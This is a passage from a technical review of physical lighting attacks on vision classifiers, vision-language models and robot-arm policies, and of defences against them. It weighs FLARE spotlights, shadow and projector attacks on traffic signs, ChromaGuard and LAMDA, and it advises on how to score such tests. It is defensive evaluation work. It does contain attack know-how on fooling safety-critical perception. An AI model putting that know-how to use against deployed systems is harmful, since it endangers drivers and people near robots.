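| LIBERO-Spatial | Normal | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Random colours | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | Normal | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | Random colours | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | Normal | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | Random colours | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

Random spotlights alone caused between 62% and 91% of the damage to the normally trained model. The comparison also slightly overstates the benefit of the search, because the random column averages 500 lights while the optimised column shows the best of 300. Some of the random lights may have been just as harmful. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 84.0% to 1.6% on LIBERO-Spatial and to between 10% and 11% on the other two groups, but the researchers report no results with random lights for it.

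In the worst case, the gripper ended up 115.5 cm from where it would have been in ordinary light, so a failing arm can swing well outside its normal workspace, which matters if people are nearby. The averages are less informative because they include only runs that succeeded in ordinary light and failed under attack, and because an arm that makes the right movement two seconds late also builds up a large distance. The distance terms did little for the search. Removing any one of the three terms still left the model with 0% success and reduced the largest deviation by less than a centimetre.

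### What the grey images reveal

In the simulated tests, random colour changes were a nearly complete defence, but the grey images suggest that they worked because the model learned to ignore colour. Ignoring colour does not hurt the robot's performance in these tasks, because it rarely has to tell two objects of the same shape apart by colour.

The grey test doesn't prove this by itself. The training changes could reduce saturation to zero, so a model trained with them might handle grey images well and still use colour when it is available. The normally trained model may have failed only because it had never seen a grey image. A task that requires colour is needed to settle the question.

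The researchers set one up on a real SO-101 arm, a low-cost robot with one camera on its wrist and one facing it. The instruction told the arm to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. The published percentages also give the share of failures in which the arm took the wrong ball, so it's possible to work out the number of runs, out of 80, behind each result:

| Model and training | Light | Success | Wrong colour | Other failure |
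|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, normal | Ordinary | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| SmolVLA, normal | Spotlight | 17 | 14 | 49 |
| SmolVLA, random colours | Ordinary | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| SmolVLA, random colours | Spotlight | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | Ordinary | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | Spotlight | 71 | 2 | 7 |
| π0.5, normal | Ordinary | 38 | 35 | 7 |
| π0.5, normal | Spotlight | 15 | 23 | 42 |
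| π0.5, random colours | Ordinary | 32 | 38 | 10 |
| π0.5, random colours | Spotlight | 38 | 37 | 5 |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | Ordinary | 41 | 39 | 0 |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | Spotlight | 44 | 33 | 3 |

After training with random colours, SmolVLA succeeded 48.8% of the time in ordinary light, compared with 78.8% for the undefended model. It took the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, which is what a colour-blind robot would do by guessing. It got better at grasping, with 4 other failures instead of 15, so a test that counted any grasped ball as a success would have shown an improvement.

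The training method makes this outcome likely. It shifts every hue by up to 180 degrees in either direction, and a shift of 120 degrees can turn the red ball blue without changing the word "red" in the instruction. The model therefore trains on balls of every colour described as "red", so it can't reliably use hue to identify the ball in the instruction.

### ChromaGuard

ChromaGuard, the researchers' own defence, makes the same random changes but leaves hue unchanged. Saturation varies from 0 to 4 times its original value, brightness from 0.2 to 3 times, contrast from 0.8 to 1.2 and sharpness from 0.5 to 1.5. The researchers call this adversarial training, but they draw the changes at random instead of searching for the most harmful ones, which would take too long.

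With ChromaGuard, SmolVLA succeeded in 95.0% of runs in ordinary light and 88.8% under the spotlight. In a separate task with a single red ball, where colour didn't matter, each condition had 40 runs:

| Training | SmolVLA, ordinary → spotlight | π0.5, ordinary → spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.5% → 0.0% | 77.5% → 25.0% |
| Random colours | 77.5% → 67.5% | 77.5% → 77.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0% → 67.5% | 80.0% → 77.5% |

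Both forms of training protected both models here. Only SmolVLA provides evidence that ChromaGuard preserves colour vision, because π0.5 chose between the two balls roughly at random even without a defence. The researchers suspect that π0.5's original training is the cause.

A harder test used a red and a pink ball, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness, the properties that ChromaGuard varies. SmolVLA with ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of 40 runs in ordinary light and 72.5% under the spotlight, compared with 65.0% and 20.0% for the undefended model. But its wrong choices rose from 3 to 11 under the spotlight. Training may be unable to prevent some of these errors, because under pure red light both balls reflect only red and the camera can separate them only by brightness.

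### How far the evidence goes

The main differences are too large to be due to chance. With 80 runs per condition, the 95% margins are between 7 and 11 points, far smaller than the gap between 88.8% and 21.3% under the spotlight. With 40 runs, the margins reach about 15 points, so the apparent gain from 67.5% to 85.0% in the single-ball task could be due to chance. These margins cover only the variation between runs of one trained model on one arm. No margin in the paper accounts for how the results might change if the same model were trained again.

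The tests of individual settings hint at how much this could matter. Each variant of ChromaGuard had 40 runs of the red-or-blue task:

| Left unchanged in training | Ordinary light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Hue only (ChromaGuard) | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| Hue and saturation | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Hue and contrast | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Hue and sharpness | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| Hue and brightness | 67.5% | 60.0% |

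Varying brightness clearly helped, as expected against a bright lamp, while varying saturation made almost no difference. Varying sharpness made a 26-point difference against the spotlight, which is harder to explain, though some of that gap may come from differences between training runs. The width of the ranges also mattered, since a version with much narrower ranges for saturation and brightness reached only 45.0% under the spotlight.

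The tests on the real arm were also limited to red, green and blue light, whereas FLARE could pick any colour in simulation. The researchers tried several candidates from the simulator on the arm and used the one that worked best. They do not say whether they repeated this selection for each defended model. They did not test yellowish bulbs, mixed colours or lamps in other positions on the arm.

The most important open question about ChromaGuard is how well it works under light that changes hue, because its training never changes hue. A red lamp turns a white tabletop pink. ChromaGuard's training images contain nothing like this, because white and grey surfaces have zero saturation, which stays at zero when multiplied by four. The defence still worked against strongly coloured lamps, perhaps because the cameras' automatic white balance removed part of the tint, or because the spotlight's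 brightness was more harmful than its colour. Repeating the test with white balance locked, and with a white lamp as bright as the coloured one, would help to separate these explanations.

Camera settings can decide the result of a lighting test on a robot. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, ran four models on the same type of arm at about 520 lux and again at about 45. They succeeded in 20 of 40 runs in the brighter room and 19 of 40 in the darker one. However, the front camera's images were only 3% darker on average and the wrist camera's 19%, most likely because automatic exposure compensated for the dimmer light. The test therefore hardly showed how the models handle dark images. Cowling recommends locking the exposure at its training setting when the aim is to test the model itself, and comparing the recorded images with the training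 images.

The cameras in the FLARE tests also used automatic exposure and white balance, yet the spotlight reduced SmolVLA's success in the single-ball task from 67.5% to zero. Automatic exposure can compensate for a dim room but not for a bright coloured patch in the middle of a table. In the purple-light experiment, where Jin and colleagues set the exposure by calibration, dimming all the lamps by half was enough to cut the success rate from 70% to 20%. The simulated navigation attack changes only the overall light intensity, which a real camera's automatic exposure might largely cancel out.

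Cowling also accidentally repeated one block of ten runs, ten minutes after the first. Both blocks had seven successes, but the outcomes matched for only six of the ten ball positions, about what chance would produce. A tester who compares two lights with ten runs each will therefore miss most real differences. Cowling calculated that such a test would detect a fall in the success rate from 70% to 40% only about 12% of the time.

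FLARE's spotlight casts shadows and reflections as well as colour, and the researchers did not test these effects separately. Reflections alone can make a robot fail more often. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) reports 40 runs of π0.5 on a real robot arm in each of three settings. The model succeeded in 77.5% of runs without mirrors, 52.5% with an upright mirror in the scene and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. In the block-stacking task, its success rate fell from 80% without mirrors to zero on the mirrored tabletop.

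## Scoring a lighting test

Papers usually report the result of a lighting test as one percentage, the attack success rate, but they calculate it in at least three ways. The percentage also doesn't show how much of the effect came from searching for harmful lighting, how much the result could vary by chance, or whether a person would have noticed anything odd about the light.

### Which images to count

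Liu and colleagues report a 54% success rate against OpenCLIP for ITA, their attack that relights a whole photograph. The model's accuracy fell from 97% to 46%, and the 54% counts every image it got wrong under attack, including the 3% it already got wrong before. Zhao and colleagues report 82% against OpenAI's CLIP for MSLA, their attack that uses a coloured triangle. Accuracy fell from 93% to 11%, and the 82% counts only that drop. MSLA's success rate would be 89% if it were calculated the same way as ITA's.

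Another option is to take only the images that the model classified correctly in ordinary light and report the share that it misclassified under the attack. The table applies all three methods to both attacks.

| Attack and model | Accuracy | All images now wrong | Fall in points | Correct images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITA, OpenCLIP | 97% → 46% | 54% | 51 | 53% |
| MSLA, OpenCLIP | 97% → 29% | 71% | 68 | 70% |
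| ITA, OpenAI CLIP | 93% → 51% | 49% | 42 | 45% |
| MSLA, OpenAI CLIP | 93% → 11% | 89% | 82 | 88% |

Testers should report the figure in the last column:

success rate = images right in ordinary light and wrong under attack ÷ images right in ordinary light

The methods give nearly the same result here because CLIP makes few mistakes on these photographs, but they differ more for weaker models. In question answering, MSLA lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 44 percentage points and OpenFlamingo's by 42. But OpenFlamingo answered only 45% of the questions correctly before the attack, so it lost 93% of its correct answers, while LLaVA-1.5 lost 65%.

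Counting every misclassified image overstates an attack's success, because it includes images the classifier already got wrong. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which simulates damaged traffic signs and compares them with shadow and laser attacks, lists "success rates" of up to 17.38% for unaltered signs. On Swin-B, one of the two classifiers with that rate, the shadow attack scored 62.41%. Leaving out the signs that the classifier already misread would lower this to about 55%.

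The percentages in the last column of the table are estimates because they assume that the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one. Light can do that, especially random light, so a tester needs the result for each image before and after the attack, not just the two totals.

Robots need a different rule because they can succeed in one run and fail in the next under the same light. If a robot has an 81% chance of success in each run and a tester repeats only the successful runs without changing anything, about 19% of the repeats will fail, and the formula above would count those failures as successful attacks. It is safer to report the robot's success rate over all runs under each light, including a second set in ordinary light.

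### How much damage random light does

A random-light control splits the total loss into two parts:

total loss = (ordinary − random) + (random − searched)

The first part measures how fragile the model is under lights chosen without regard to their effect, and the second measures how much the search added. The table gives accuracy for ITA, and task success for the normally trained SmolVLA under FLARE, the spotlight attack on robot arms.

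| Test | Ordinary | Random | Searched | Share of loss from random light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITA, OpenCLIP | 97% | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| ITA, Meta-CLIP | 98% | 81% | 64% | 50% |
| ITA, EVA-CLIP | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| ITA, OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 67% | 51% | 62% |
| FLARE, LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 81% |
| FLARE, LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 91% |
| FLARE, LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 62% |

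On LIBERO-Spatial, random spotlights caused 65.8 of the 81.2 points lost. This is worse for the robot's owner than if the loss had required a clever attack, because a badly placed lamp could cause the same failure by accident. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, which presents FLARE, cites earlier work in which four robot models fell from at least 90% success to almost none after small changes to the task or the objects' positions. It likewise argues that such models generalise poorly rather than being especially vulnerable to sophisticated attacks.

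Part of this fragility may come from the model's training. The simulator did not draw shadows or reflections during training, but it did in every test, including those in ordinary light. The model could still cope with some shadows, since it succeeded 81.2% of the time.

The random share does not predict accidents either, because FLARE drew its random spotlights evenly from the full range of colours, so a deep green lamp was as likely as a nearly white one. To estimate the risk in a particular kitchen or warehouse, a tester should draw the lights from those found there.

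A search also has an advantage over a single random light because it tries many lights. In the ITA test, random lights made OpenCLIP misname about 27% of the photographs it had named correctly. ITA's search, with up to 4,000 attempts, raised this to only 53%. If every light had the same 27% chance of causing an error with every photograph, ten random lights would be enough to reach 96%. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain photographs that are misnamed under many lights, while nearly every light leaves the rest correctly named. (ITA's algorithm, as printed, ends by drawing a fresh light instead of keeping the most harmful one it tried, which may have lowered its success rate.) A fairer control would try as many random lights as the search does and keep the worst. Any remaining gap would then show the value of the search itself.

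MSLA has no random-light control, so it is unknown how much of the 82-point fall required an optimised triangle. Adding one would have taken almost no extra work, because MSLA's genetic algorithm already starts with 50 random triangles for each photograph. It would have been enough to record how often the first of these fooled the model.

FLARE's test on a real robot arm also did not include random spotlights for comparison. The fall from 78.8% to 21.3% in the two-colour task therefore combines the effect of the search with the effect of any bright coloured lamp. The FLASH test used steady light and random flashes as controls, which shows that such a comparison is practical with real equipment.

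### How far chance can move the result

A different set of 300 photographs would have given a slightly different accuracy. The usual 95% margin for a percentage p measured on n independent images is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

OpenCLIP scored 46% on 300 images, which gives a margin of error of 5.6 points, so its accuracy on similar photographs is probably between 40% and 52%. Halving the margin would take 1,200 images.

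Even this margin may be too narrow, because the photographs come from 30 categories with ten images each. If pictures in the same category tend to fail together, the 300 photographs provide less information than 300 unrelated ones would. A correlation of only 0.1 within categories would widen the margin to 7.8 points when applying the result to other kinds of objects.

The random share is less certain than the accuracies it is calculated from. OpenCLIP's 51% could plausibly be between about 40% and 60%. EVA-CLIP lost only 14 points in total, so the range for its 36% is wider, roughly 10% to 60%, and the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

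When an attack has a small effect, records of individual images help show whether chance could explain it. The natural-light attack lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 97% to 94%, a net loss of nine photographs, but those accuracies don't show how many photographs went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If nine became wrong and none became right, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce so uneven a split only about four times in 1,000. If 18 became wrong and nine became right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12 times in 100.

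The simple formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero when every trial has the same outcome. It would do so for the undefended SmolVLA, which failed all 40 runs of the single-ball task under FLARE's spotlight. FLARE used the Wilson interval instead, which allows for a true success rate of up to 8.8%.

Choosing the most harmful of several lights introduces another error, because that light may have ranked first by chance. Testing it again on new images or runs and reporting only the second result corrects this.

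### Naturalness scores from software

An attack that turns a photograph solid green would fool most models, so researchers also try to measure whether the altered image still looks natural. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score images on a four-point scale for visual naturalness, physical consistency and how likely they were to be adversarial. The table gives the average scores for images made to fool each model.

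| Images | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Natural light | 2.32 | 2.14 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| Shadow | 2.11 | 1.91 | 2.03 | 1.78 |
| ITA, random lights | 2.56 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.33 |
| ITA, optimised | 2.11 | 2.15 | 2.17 | 2.15 |

On OpenCLIP, ITA scored 2.11 for naturalness, the same as the shadow attack, lower than the natural-light attack and far lower than the untouched photographs. These figures do not support the paper's claim that ITA fooled OpenCLIP while "maintaining a high naturalness score". The abstract's milder phrase, "competitive naturalness", is fair, since ITA slightly outscored both earlier attacks on the other three models.

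Some of those leads are too small to matter. ITA beat the natural-light attack by 0.01 on both Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP and by 0.08 on OpenAI's CLIP. Random lights don't depend on the model under attack, yet their scores range from 2.24 to 2.56. That spread of 0.32 must come from the particular lights drawn or from inconsistent grading, and it is at least four times as large as any of the three leads.

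Random relighting, before any search, causes most of the drop in GPT-4o's naturalness scores. It accounts for 1.09 of the 1.54 points lost on OpenCLIP and 1.41 of the 1.50 lost on Meta-CLIP.

These averages also include both successful and failed attacks. If the images that fooled the model were the least natural ones, the average would not show this, so testers should score the successful images separately. GPT-4o is also a vision-language model, so the same light could mislead both the target and the judge.

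Zhao and colleagues say they followed ITA's test procedure, but they published no naturalness scores for MSLA. They limited the triangle's size because larger ones looked like an obstruction, without measuring how noticeable the smaller ones were.

Yang and colleagues used a simpler measure, NIQE, for LightD, their relighting attack that starts from ChatGPT's suggestions. NIQE compares an image's statistical properties with those of ordinary photographs, and lower scores are better. In the captioning test on CLIPCap, the original COCO photographs scored 9.530 and LightD's altered versions scored 8.650, so the attacked images were more natural than the originals by this measure. When the target was BLIP, the originals scored better, at 5.788 compared with 9.783 for LightD's versions.

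The scores for the unaltered photographs ranged from 5.788 to 9.530 across the three captioning models, although the photographs came from the same dataset. Differences in image size or preparation may be responsible. An index that varies this much on unaltered photographs cannot show whether a person would find a pink glow in a kitchen suspicious.

### What people noticed

Few researchers ask people whether an attack looks natural. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty claimed their attack was natural or stealthy, but 11 of those ran no experiment to check, and only five asked human participants.

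*Adversarial Wear and Tear* provides the clearest ratings for lighting attacks. In its study, 32 people rated the realism of pictures of real and altered traffic signs from 1 to 5. Real signs averaged 4.17, the paper's own attack 3.66, simulated laser beams 2.17 and simulated shadows 1.66. The overall differences were statistically significant.

The shadow attack's last place counts against its claimed advantage, which is that shadows are natural. But the participants saw drawn shadows, and a real shadow cast by cardboard would have the right colours and softer edges. They also judged the pictures in groups that contained the real sign, which may have made the alterations easier to spot. And the researchers had an interest in seeing the older attacks do badly.

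Viewing conditions can change which attack looks more natural. Li and colleagues had 126 people rate the naturalness of 2,688 simulated pictures of cars, with and without adversarial patterns on the bodywork, showing each picture for 2.5 seconds. Untouched cars averaged 3.93 out of 5, and the most natural attack averaged 2.77. The attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and changing the conditions improved the scores by up to 34.73%. One attack was rated more natural than another overall but less natural at 10 m. None of these attacks used light, but the result is a reason to collect ratings at several distances and light levels.

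Li and colleagues also included cars with harmless painted designs. A lighting study could similarly add scenes under unusual but harmless light, such as light from a shop sign. Without these scenes, participants may rate an attack as unnatural merely because coloured light is rare.

Testers should also ask people what they see. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a study in which 121 people answered separate questions about which sign a picture showed and whether it looked ordinary. The attacks were meant to make a model detect a stop sign where a person would not see one. But one attack included the word "STOP", and 68% of the participants saw a stop sign too, so the model's answer was hardly a mistake. In a lighting test, testers should check whether people can still name the object and leave out any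 image in which most of them cannot.

A rating shows how odd a picture looks to someone asked to judge it, but not whether a driver would notice. The key-press test in the lane-detection study came closer to measuring that.

### What to report from a physical test

Lovisotto and colleagues described their road test of projected light in enough detail for someone else to repeat most of it. Besides the light level, distances and speed given earlier, they recorded the sign's height, the phone model and its frame rate, and noted that the car's headlights were on. Headlights can matter at dusk but are negligible in daylight. According to Zimmer and colleagues, European rules limit them to about 22 lux at the height of a typical sign 9 m away, which is nearly a fifth of the 120 lux in that road test.

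By contrast, the description of MSLA's flashlight test lacks distances and angles as well as light levels.

One camera position is rarely enough, because an attack's success can vary with where the camera is. Zimmer and colleagues filmed their infrared patterns from 4 to 9 m away in steps of 1 m, and shifted the camera half a metre to either side to imitate different positions in a lane, with viewing angles from 10° to 27°. The attack succeeded less often along the line closest to the sign's axis, where the lamp's reflection became more prominent.

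The tester should also report the camera settings, including whether automatic exposure and white balance were on and, if so, the values the camera set. For attacks with sunlight, the date, time and location are useful. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* gives the time of its field test (10 in the morning, in winter) and the measurements of the panel and stripes. Another team could reconstruct the angle of the sun from these details if it also knew the place and date.

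Frames and objects need separate counts. Lovisotto and colleagues filmed at 240 frames per second, so each approach from 18 m to 7 m produced 630 to 950 frames. An ordinary camera at 30 frames per second would have produced about 80 to 120. The extra frames show the same sign, pattern and light, so they add very little evidence about other signs.

The outdoor shadow test by Zhong and colleagues shows how large the difference between counting frames and counting signs can be. The classifier misread all 220 frames, but they all came from one sign. Counted by sign, that is one success in one attempt, with a Wilson interval of 21% to 100%. In their stairwell test, the attack fooled the classifier on all four signs in nearly every frame, which gives a narrower interval of 51% to 100%.

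To convert per-frame results into a result for each object, the tester has to decide how many wrong frames count as a failure. This choice changed the result from 84% to 52% for the shadows on approaching signs, so the tester should make it before filming. The longest unbroken run of wrong frames is also worth reporting.

Failed attempts are easy to leave out. The lane study repeated its miniature road test "multiple times" without giving a number, and FLARE tried several spotlights on the real arm before picking the most effective. Neither practice is wrong, but a reader needs to know how many lights, positions and objects were tried. Gnanasambandam and colleagues published all 64 of their projector attacks, including the 33 failures, which is the only reason we know that a cardigan was far easier to disguise than a teddy bear.

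### A short checklist

- Give the number of images the model got right in ordinary light, and the share of them that the attack broke. For robots, give success over all runs.
- Test random lights of the same kind and strength, with as many attempts as the search had.
- Retest the chosen light on new images or runs, and give a 95% margin based on the number of independent objects or runs.
- Have people name the object and rate the picture, alongside untouched scenes and scenes in unusual but harmless light.
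- For physical tests, record distances, angles, lux with the added light on and off, and camera settings.
- Count frames and objects separately, with the failure threshold fixed in advance.
- List every light, object and position tried, including those that failed.

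## Choosing and checking a defence

A defence can act at the camera, on the stored image, on the model, or in the system that uses the model's output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues surveyed defences for classifiers and object detectors and concluded that each tends to work against particular attacks and that none works against all of them. A tester should therefore choose a defence that suits the kinds of light expected at the site. The strictest check is an adaptive attack, in which the tester optimises the light again, this time against the defended model.

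### Filters and exposure

The spinning infrared display fooled neither of the two classifiers tested with an infrared filter on the camera, but the filter makes the camera less useful in the dark and doesn't stop attacks that use visible light. Automatic exposure can compensate for a dimmer room, as in Cowling's robot test. But it sets one exposure for the whole picture, so it cannot brighten only the shaded half of a sign.

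Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, also mention barriers around signs to block projected light. They object that barriers and filters require new hardware, and that most defences assume the attack is known in advance.

### Repairing the image

Cao and colleagues propose SafeSign, a program that repairs the image of a sign before an unchanged classifier classifies it. A moving car photographs each sign from several positions, and SafeSign combines these views into one repaired image. To create training data, a second network adds artificial disturbances to clean signs, using masks that control whether the disturbances cover part or all of the sign.

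The team tested SafeSign with three recognition models against infrared, laser, shadow and projector attacks. The abstract gives an average accuracy gain of 54.8%, but the introduction gives "up to 54.8%", so the typical gain may be smaller. The extra views are of limited help because a patch of light on the sign appears in all of them. A repair network trained on a fixed set of signs could also turn an unfamiliar sign into a familiar one, so the clean test should include signs absent from its training data.

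Shadow removal, a narrower form of repair, can leave bright gaps behind, and the lane-detection researchers attribute their false lines to these gaps. The removal networks also have weaknesses, and *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* describes a benchmark that researchers built to test them with the shadow-adaptive noise discussed earlier. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the shadow attack's damage such a network would undo on traffic signs.

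In *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*, Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) searched for rain that fools a classifier, then mixed several layers of it into the training images of two rain-removal networks. Four classifiers were 95.9% to 99.8% accurate on dry images and 54.5% to 58.4% accurate on rainy ones. Ordinary rain removal raised accuracy on the rainy images to between 82.4% and 85.8%, and with the adversarially trained networks it rose to between 85.6% and 88.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary rain removal, and adversarial training added about three percentage points.

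This test used ordinary rain. Adversarial rain covering the same area fooled one of the classifiers, Inception v3, on 98.6% of images, compared with 45.5% for ordinary rain. Zhai and colleagues did not report how much accuracy rain removal would restore against adversarial rain, or how much it lowers accuracy on images without rain.

A rain-removal network gives an attacker a second target. In *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022) changed each pixel of rainy street scenes by at most 1 to 8 levels out of 255. The rainy images had a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.7 decibels, where a higher value means a closer match to the dry scene. Six networks normally raised this to between 30.2 and 36.3. Under attack, the average fell to between 11.1 and 13.2, so every network left the picture worse than the rain had. These changes require access to the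 stored image, and it is unknown whether a lamp could have the same effect.

### Purification by generative models

Purification is a more general clean-up, in which a generative model redraws the whole image before it reaches the classifier. A diffusion purifier adds random noise to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise in steps. *NADD* (2026) presents purification as a complement to adversarial training, which still generalises poorly to new attacks unless the model is retrained.

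More noise gives more protection but removes more detail. In a comparison in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), raising one purifier's noise setting increased its accuracy under attack from 77.62% to 81.56% but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 91.38% to 89.23%. Across all the purifiers compared, clean accuracy ranged from 84.45% to 94.31%.

These figures come from attacks on stored images and may not apply to attacks that use light. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth the disturbance out. A shadow is already smooth except at its edge, so smoothing may do little to remove it. The photographs used to train generative models also contain many shadows, so this training is unlikely to teach a purifier to remove them.

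*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tests defences against a related attack, in which an image generator changes a sign's whole appearance. Even at high strength, most of the image-processing defences stopped only some of the attacks. A detector for adversarial patches barely affected the detection of normal signs (the system still detected 97% of them), but it seemed to give the weakest protection. The researchers attribute this weakness to how natural the altered signs look.

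### Training on shadows

Zhong and colleagues retrained their two sign classifiers with a randomly placed shadow of random darkness on each training image, because searching for the worst shadow every time would have taken too long. They then reran their attack on the retrained models, which makes this an adaptive test.

The share of signs that survived the attack rose from 1.73% to 40.93% on LISA and from 9.53% to 25.57% on GTSRB, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on both. The average number of queries per successful attack rose from 91 to 850 on LISA and from 127 to 465 on GTSRB. The attack still succeeded on most signs in both datasets.

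Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, improved on this by giving the classifier a fourth channel besides red, green and blue. The channel holds either an edge map or a threshold map. The threshold map marks each pixel that is brighter than a weighted average of the three-by-three block around it. If a shadow halves the light on the whole block, the pixel and the average both halve, so the map stays the same there. It changes only along the shadow's edge, or where the shadow is so dark that the differences in brightness between pixels disappear.

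The table gives the percentage of GTSRB signs that survived the attack. A lower k means a darker shadow.

| k | No defence | Random shadows | Shadows and threshold map | Shadows and edge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.6 | 15.9 | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.43 | 9.5 | 28.4 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| 0.70 | 33.3 | 55.3 | 78.6 | 85.5 |

The extra channel lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it hides the gradient from an attacker, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. That matters little here, because the shadow search doesn't use gradients. But they tested only the original triangular shadows, and an attacker who knew about the extra channel might do better with a shape that has more corners, which would create more false edges. They call their result a starting point and say it is too weak for a critical task like sign recognition.

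It is unknown whether training on shadows helps against other kinds of light. Zhong and colleagues tested only shadows. Wang and colleagues say that their defence also withstands other optical attacks, but in the same paper they call testing it on those attacks impractical.

Evidence from other attacks suggests that training against one kind of disturbance often doesn't protect against another. Zhai and colleagues attacked three classifiers trained to resist pixel noise. Noise fooled them on 7% to 16% of images, while rain found by the same search method fooled them on 59% to 68%. The team did not test these three models in ordinary rain, so some of that gap may be due to the rain itself rather than the search. In the optical-flow study, training on random snow barely changed the effect of random fog.

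### LAMDA

In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (August 2026), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé presented LAMDA, a defence that trains only on clean images. It uses written descriptions of signs to guide an ordinary image classifier.

Before training, a vision-language model called NVILA describes the shape, colours, border and symbols of sample signs in one sentence each. OpenCLIP's text encoder turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, and the program averages them to get one list per class. It makes a second set from short class names, such as "speed limit 50". Neither set changes during training, which minimises the sum of three losses:

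L = L(label) + λ · L(description) + μ · L(name)

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong label. For the second, a small added network converts the classifier's image features into the same kind of list as the descriptions, and the term falls as the result gets closer to the correct description than to the others. The third uses the similarity between class names as a softer target, so confusing two speed limits is penalised less than confusing a speed limit with a stop sign. The team set λ and μ to 1 in the main tests. After training, they discard the text and the added network, so the finished classifier runs as fast as an undefended one.

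They tested four architectures on GTSRB and LISA under the natural-light attack, the shadow attack and RP2, which uses printed stickers. The table gives percentage accuracy with ordinary training and with LAMDA.

| Dataset and architecture | Natural light | Shadow | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 75.8 → 79.4 | 61.4 → 73.9 | 50.4 → 54.8 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 73.8 → 76.1 | 56.7 → 65.9 | 55.3 → 60.4 |
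| GTSRB, Swin-T | 75.6 → 76.6 | 71.1 → 74.4 | 66.9 → 69.1 |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 71.1 → 75.4 | 68.1 → 76.3 | 58.9 → 60.8 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 48.4 → 50.9 | 61.6 → 66.3 | 51.5 → 55.1 |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | 42.3 → 55.5 | 58.4 → 64.8 | 56.8 → 64.6 |
| LISA, Swin-T | 40.8 → 52.1 | 60.5 → 65.1 | 53.0 → 55.1 |
| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 43.3 → 44.7 | 60.2 → 70.3 | 43.6 → 46.5 |

LAMDA improved all 24 results, and none of the nine defences compared with it did. Several of those defences were designed to remove fine noise, and they often lowered accuracy under shadow attacks. On ResNet-18 with GTSRB, JPEG compression raised accuracy under the sticker attack by 8.7 points, twice LAMDA's gain, but lowered it under the shadow attack by 11.8 points. The team left out adversarial training because it needs attacked images, so the study does not show whether LAMDA beats training on random shadows.

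A team should reproduce LAMDA's clean results before relying on them. LAMDA lowered clean accuracy in only one of the eight cases, by 0.23 points, and raised all four architectures on GTSRB from between 96.0% and 99.5% to 99.99%. That is a remarkable improvement, since GTSRB's standard test set has 12,630 images and each model would have made about one mistake.

The choice of λ and μ may also exaggerate the method's benefit. With ResNet-18 on GTSRB, accuracy under shadows rose by 12.5 points with both set to 1, but by 5.1 with λ set to 2, and by 3.0 or 4.9 with only one of the two added losses. The 72 models in this comparison amount to one training run per setting, so the 12.5-point peak may be partly due to chance. When the team replaced the sign descriptions with irrelevant text as a control, accuracy under shadows was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training. The content of the text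 therefore seems to matter, though this control covered only ResNet-18.

### Why fixed attack images are not enough

MohajerAnsari and colleagues made their attack images to fool one fixed classifier per dataset and reused them for every model. The undefended ResNet-18 still classified 61.4% of the shaded GTSRB signs correctly. When Zhong and colleagues attacked the fixed GTSRB classifier directly, it classified fewer than 10% of the signs correctly. A shadow made for one model often fails on another, so LAMDA's 73.9% can't be compared with the 25.57% for training on random shadows, which was measured using a new search for shadows that fool the trained model.

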